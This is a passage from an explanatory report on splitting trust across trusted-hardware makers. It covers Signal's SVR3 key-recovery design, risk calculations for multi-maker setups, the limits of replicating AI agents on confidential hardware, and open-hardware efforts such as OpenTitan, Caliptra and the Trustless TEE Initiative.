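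The drawback is lower availability, because all three groups have to be working before anyone can recover a key. Signal's *SecureValueRecovery2*, the description that accompanies the source code, accepts this and describes discarding every secret as preferable to leaking one. If a group failed, most users would lose nothing, because their phones keep a copy of the secret and can make a new backup. But anyone who had lost their phone by then could lose the key permanently.

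Connell and colleagues considered dividing the secret among independent organisations, but concluded that trustworthy ones are hard to find and expensive. Signal therefore operates all three groups and writes their software. The groups use different hardware but largely the same enclave program, so a bug in that program could compromise all three at once.

Signal has had bugs of this kind in another service, the SGX enclave that matches users' contacts. CyberInsider reported that researchers at the security firm V12 found two flaws in it. A malicious server operator could have used either one to extract the enclave's private key, even though Intel's hardware was working as designed. Signal has fixed both. Users also have to trust Signal's app, which holds the list of acceptable measurements and handles the PIN before any server is involved.

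### Whether Signal uses the design today

Signal very probably does not use the three-maker design now. In July 2024, Connell and colleagues reported that Signal had rolled out part of SVR3 to millions of users and was still deploying the full system. On 31 January 2025, Signal removed a field for SVR3 credentials from its server code, calling the field deprecated. Signal's release notes for versions 0.74 to 0.79 of its client library mention new enclaves for SVR2 (SVR3's predecessor) and a new service called SVR-B, but not SVR3. No reason appears in these records.

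SVR2 runs only on Intel SGX, so its users again depend on one maker. Intel has announced its last server generation with SGX.

Signal's newer message backups use a 64-character recovery key that the user's device generates, according to MacRumors' *Signal Private Messenger Rolls Out Secure Backups for iPhone* (2025). Nobody can guess such a key, so it doesn't need hardware that counts attempts, but the user has to keep it safe. Funke and Gellert (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End-Encrypted Key Retrieval in Backup Protocols*, find that simple recovery codes can resist large-scale attackers substantially better than PIN-based schemes, and that many of the more complex designs add single points of failure.

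SVR3 is complicated mainly because people can't remember long keys and use PINs instead. A software firm can protect an agent's stored data with a long random key divided among several key brokers, so it doesn't need the parts of SVR3 that handle PINs.

### How much splitting helps

Suppose again that each maker has an illustrative, independent 5% chance per year of someone breaking its attestation. An agent that needs a sound CPU and a sound GPU from different makers fails if either one fails:

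1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

Manifold's network of rented AI servers depends on both Intel and NVIDIA, because the design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* requires a TDX processor and an NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing.

A design that fails only when two makers fall together has a risk of 0.05², or 0.25%. If an attacker needs any two makers out of three, the risk is:

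3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

These results depend heavily on independence. Now add a 2% chance per year of a shared cause, meaning one event that breaks every maker in the design. The risk for the two-maker design becomes:

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.0025) ≈ 2.2%

| What has to fail | Independent failures only | With a 2% shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The only maker | 5% | 6.9% |
| Either of two makers | 9.75% | 11.6% |
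| Both of two makers | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| Any two of three makers | 0.725% | 2.7% |
| All three makers | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

Dividing a secret between two makers cuts the risk to a twentieth of the risk with one maker if the shared cause is absent, but only to about a third if it is present. When the shared cause is present, requiring an attacker to break a third maker as well makes almost no difference, because it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

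A single weakness could realistically compromise both Intel and AMD hardware because the two firms made similar design choices. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes how Battering RAM, an attack on the link between processor and memory, compromised both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. The WireTap team had independently found a similar attack on SGX, and the two papers appeared within days of each other. The TEE.fail attack also extracted keys from both makers' machines. Both firms encrypt memory deterministically, and neither has promised a fix.

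But a method that works on both makers' chips doesn't give the attacker access to both machines. An attacker using it against SVR3 would have to enter a Microsoft data centre and a Google one, and still get past AWS, where Nitro's lack of memory encryption might help an insider. The 2% figure may therefore be too high for a system like Signal's, but it is probably far too low for an open network where the attacker can buy and connect both an Intel and an AMD server.

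Unfixable flaws create another problem. Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to break several kinds of TEE in the time it takes Signal to learn of a flaw and replace the affected servers, because makers patch many vulnerabilities quickly. Even an ordinary replacement is slow, since a new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach all users. No patch exists for TEE.fail, so an attacker can break Intel's part in one year and wait for a flaw in AMD's.

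With the same 5% figure, the chance that someone breaks a given maker within five years is about 23%. If the attacker can keep whatever they steal, the chance of losing both makers' parts in that time is about 5.1%. If every break were repaired and every secret replaced at the end of each year, it would be about 1.2%.

Regularly replacing the stored shares makes previously stolen shares useless. In Signal's design, each new backup gets new server keys, so a share stolen from an earlier backup doesn't work with a newer one. *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit* (Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers, 2026) proposes a backup system that goes further and regularly rotates the servers themselves, each with independent keys. The paper also warns that some proposed backup systems implicitly rely on TEE makers' certificate systems, which creates a few keys whose loss would be catastrophic.

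### Why copying a task protects results but exposes secrets

Dividing a secret among several machines is different from giving each one a full copy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that copying improves integrity but weakens confidentiality. If several operators run the same task, one honest operator can reveal that another has changed the result, but if they all hold the same secret, any one of them can leak it.

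Suppose the software firm in the payment example runs three copies of its agent on chips from three makers, and the bank makes a payment only if two copies request it. With the 5% figure, an attacker can force a false payment with a probability of 0.725%, down from 5% with one machine. But each copy also holds the customer's invoices and messages, and the chance that at least one copy exposes them is:

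1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

The same arrangement makes false payments about seven times less likely and a leak almost three times more likely.

Signal's servers show both effects. Its production plan has seven servers in each cloud, all with a copy of that cloud's part of the secrets, so that a crash doesn't destroy the data. An attacker could try to get extra PIN guesses by restoring a server's old memory contents, which would return its count of guesses to an earlier value. Because the servers check one another's records, the attacker would have to do this to at least three of the seven at once. But breaking into one server could be enough to steal that cloud's part of the secrets.

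Threshold signatures let an agent gain the benefit of several machines without putting its whole payment key on each one. Each copy of the agent holds a share of the key, and two copies can sign a payment together without ever assembling the key. Connell and colleagues note that cryptocurrency wallets already distribute keys across secure hardware to avoid keeping the whole key in one place. The invoices are still exposed on every machine, because each copy has to read them to decide what to pay.

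Multi-party computation could in principle protect the invoices too. It lets several machines compute a result together while each holds only fragments of the data. The Ritual engineer recommends it when a single compromised location would otherwise expose everything, but warns that it adds delay and network traffic and reduces throughput. These drawbacks usually make it impractical for a large language model.

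### Why agents are harder to split than keys

Signal can conveniently recombine the shares on the user's phone, because the phone belongs to the user and is outside all three clouds. An agent has no equivalent device. If three key brokers each send it a share of an ordinary password, the agent assembles the password in its own memory, and the password's security then depends on that one machine. Splitting therefore protects the password only in storage. To protect it in use as well, the bank would have to accept threshold signatures or approvals from several machines.

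Copies of a model are also harder to compare than copies of an ordinary program, because the same model can produce different text on different hardware. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different chips group a model's additions differently. Most of these differences don't affect the text, but one can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer.

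An honest copy could therefore look as if someone had tampered with it. The bank can avoid many false alarms by comparing only the proposed action, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, and not the wording. This works for a routine invoice but badly for open-ended tasks, where two honest copies may choose different but equally reasonable actions.

The shortage of GPU makers with established attestation limits the benefit further. Suppose one copy runs on Intel and NVIDIA, another on AMD and NVIDIA, and a payment needs both. An attacker succeeds by breaking NVIDIA alone, or by breaking Intel and AMD:

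1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.0025) ≈ 5.2%

This is better than the 9.75% for a single copy, but NVIDIA now accounts for almost all of the risk. Adding more processor makers would hardly change the result.

Apple's chips are one alternative to NVIDIA's. Darkbloom, a project by Eigen Labs, runs AI models on strangers' Macs and uses Apple's attestation to check the Macs. According to the Ritual engineer, macOS keeps the Mac's owner from accessing the data, but the hardware doesn't encrypt the memory. The engineer considers this protection roughly as strong as a hardened Linux container. Eigen Labs also runs the central coordinator and keeps the source code proprietary, so a customer would depend on Apple and Eigen Labs instead of NVIDIA.

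Cost is the last obstacle. SVR3 stores fewer than 200 bytes per user on each server, and Connell and colleagues put its cost at $0.0025 per user per year. But each copy of an agent needs enough hardware to run the whole model. If a suitable GPU server costs $3 an hour, running one copy for a year costs about $26,000, and running three costs about $79,000. Most firms would do better to run one agent and split only its authority, for example by requiring a separate machine with another maker's processor to approve payments above a limit. That machine can apply simple rules without a model, so it doesn't need a GPU.

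### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Splitting trust across several makers limits the damage when one maker's chip turns out to be unsafe, but outsiders still can't see how the chip works. Makers of open designs publish the circuits and firmware so that outsiders can inspect them.

OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip that holds keys and checks a computer's firmware as the computer starts. Google launched the project with partners in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, manages it. Anyone can read and reuse the digital circuit design, the firmware, the tests and the documentation. Some parts, including the flash memory, the fuses and the analogue sensors that detect tampering, are still closed because they belong to suppliers or depend on the factory's process.

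Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, began making production chips in 2025. Google planned to put them in Chromebooks first and in its data centres later. Chromebooks with the chip were very probably on sale by late 2026. The firm that has the chip made, which the project calls the silicon creator, certifies each chip's identity. A buyer can install its own keys for approving the chip's main software, but the creator's keys still control the earliest replaceable code.

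OpenTitan could do the job of a TPM by recording which firmware and hypervisor a host started. An agent couldn't run inside it, because the chip is far too small and doesn't encrypt a server's main memory, so the agent's confidential virtual machine would still need an Intel or AMD processor.

Caliptra is an open hardware block that chip makers can build into larger processors, GPUs and other devices, including the kinds of chips that agents use. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. It measures the first firmware the device runs and creates the keys that sign those measurements. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, publishes the circuit design and the firmware. The project released version 1.0 in 2024 and later added cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

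A new hardware block takes years to reach finished products, so in late 2026 Caliptra was still mainly a design that makers were building into their chips. EPYC Milan and the H100 went on sale before Caliptra 1.0 existed. A future processor with Caliptra would still have a certificate from its maker, and the circuits that encrypt memory and isolate virtual machines would remain outside the open block.

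Caliptra gives buyers some protection against a secret copied in the factory. A buyer can permanently write its own random values into the chip, and Caliptra mixes them into a second identity key. Someone with only the factory secret can't compute this key. But the factory identity certifies the second key, so a thief with the factory secret could certify a false one. As with a reset of an Intel server, relying parties benefit only if they check the second key against the owner's list.

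Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the start-up code of AMD's Milan chips before they could extract the seed. If AMD had published that code, outsiders might have found the flaw before AMD built it permanently into the silicon. Openness probably wouldn't have prevented TEE.fail, because Intel's engineers had described the weakness of the memory encryption in 2021 and Intel sold the chips anyway.

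Publishing a design also doesn't show that a particular chip follows it. Silicon has no equivalent of a reproducible build. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a factory could weaken a chip's random number generator by chemically treating some transistors differently, without changing the visible layout. A buyer of an OpenTitan or Caliptra chip still has to trust the factory to build the published circuit, and the certifying firm to sign only genuine chips and keep its signing key safe.

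### The Trustless TEE Initiative

The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to remove more of this trust with open hardware that doesn't depend on Intel, AMD or a cloud operator. The Ritual engineer describes three lines of work.

UCLouvain, a Belgian university, and SIMPLE-Crypto, an open-source cryptography group, are working on a signing chip that doesn't store its key. The chip would regenerate the key whenever needed using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny, uncontrolled differences between chips into a number unique to each one. Probing the silicon would tend to destroy those differences. An engineer who had called extracting the key "physically impossible" revised the wording after a reader objected and suggested calling it infeasible under stated assumptions.

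A PUF could make it harder for a maker to keep a database of chip secrets, since nobody has to write the key into the chip. It wouldn't remove the need for a certificate or for trust in its issuer. A PUF signer also wouldn't protect an agent's data in main memory, where the TEE.fail equipment intercepts it.

Another part of the initiative combines open silicon with IRIS, a method for inspecting a chip without destroying it. IRIS shines infrared light through the back of the silicon and photographs the structures inside. A buyer can compare the image with the published layout and notice a large added or missing block. The method can't resolve individual transistors in modern chips, so a small change could go undetected. It also requires packaging that leaves the back of the chip visible.

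Fabric Cryptography, a chip company, is leading the work on a complete new TEE, the part that could eventually run an agent. It is the furthest from completion because it needs a feasibility study before construction can start. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the Ritual engineer expects the projects to cost millions of dollars.

According to the engineer's 2026 account, the initiative had no hardware close to production, so a relying party had no factory or certifier to assess yet. The plan is for a community to have the chips made. Unless that community owns a factory, it will have to send its design to a commercial one and find a way to check the chips it receives.
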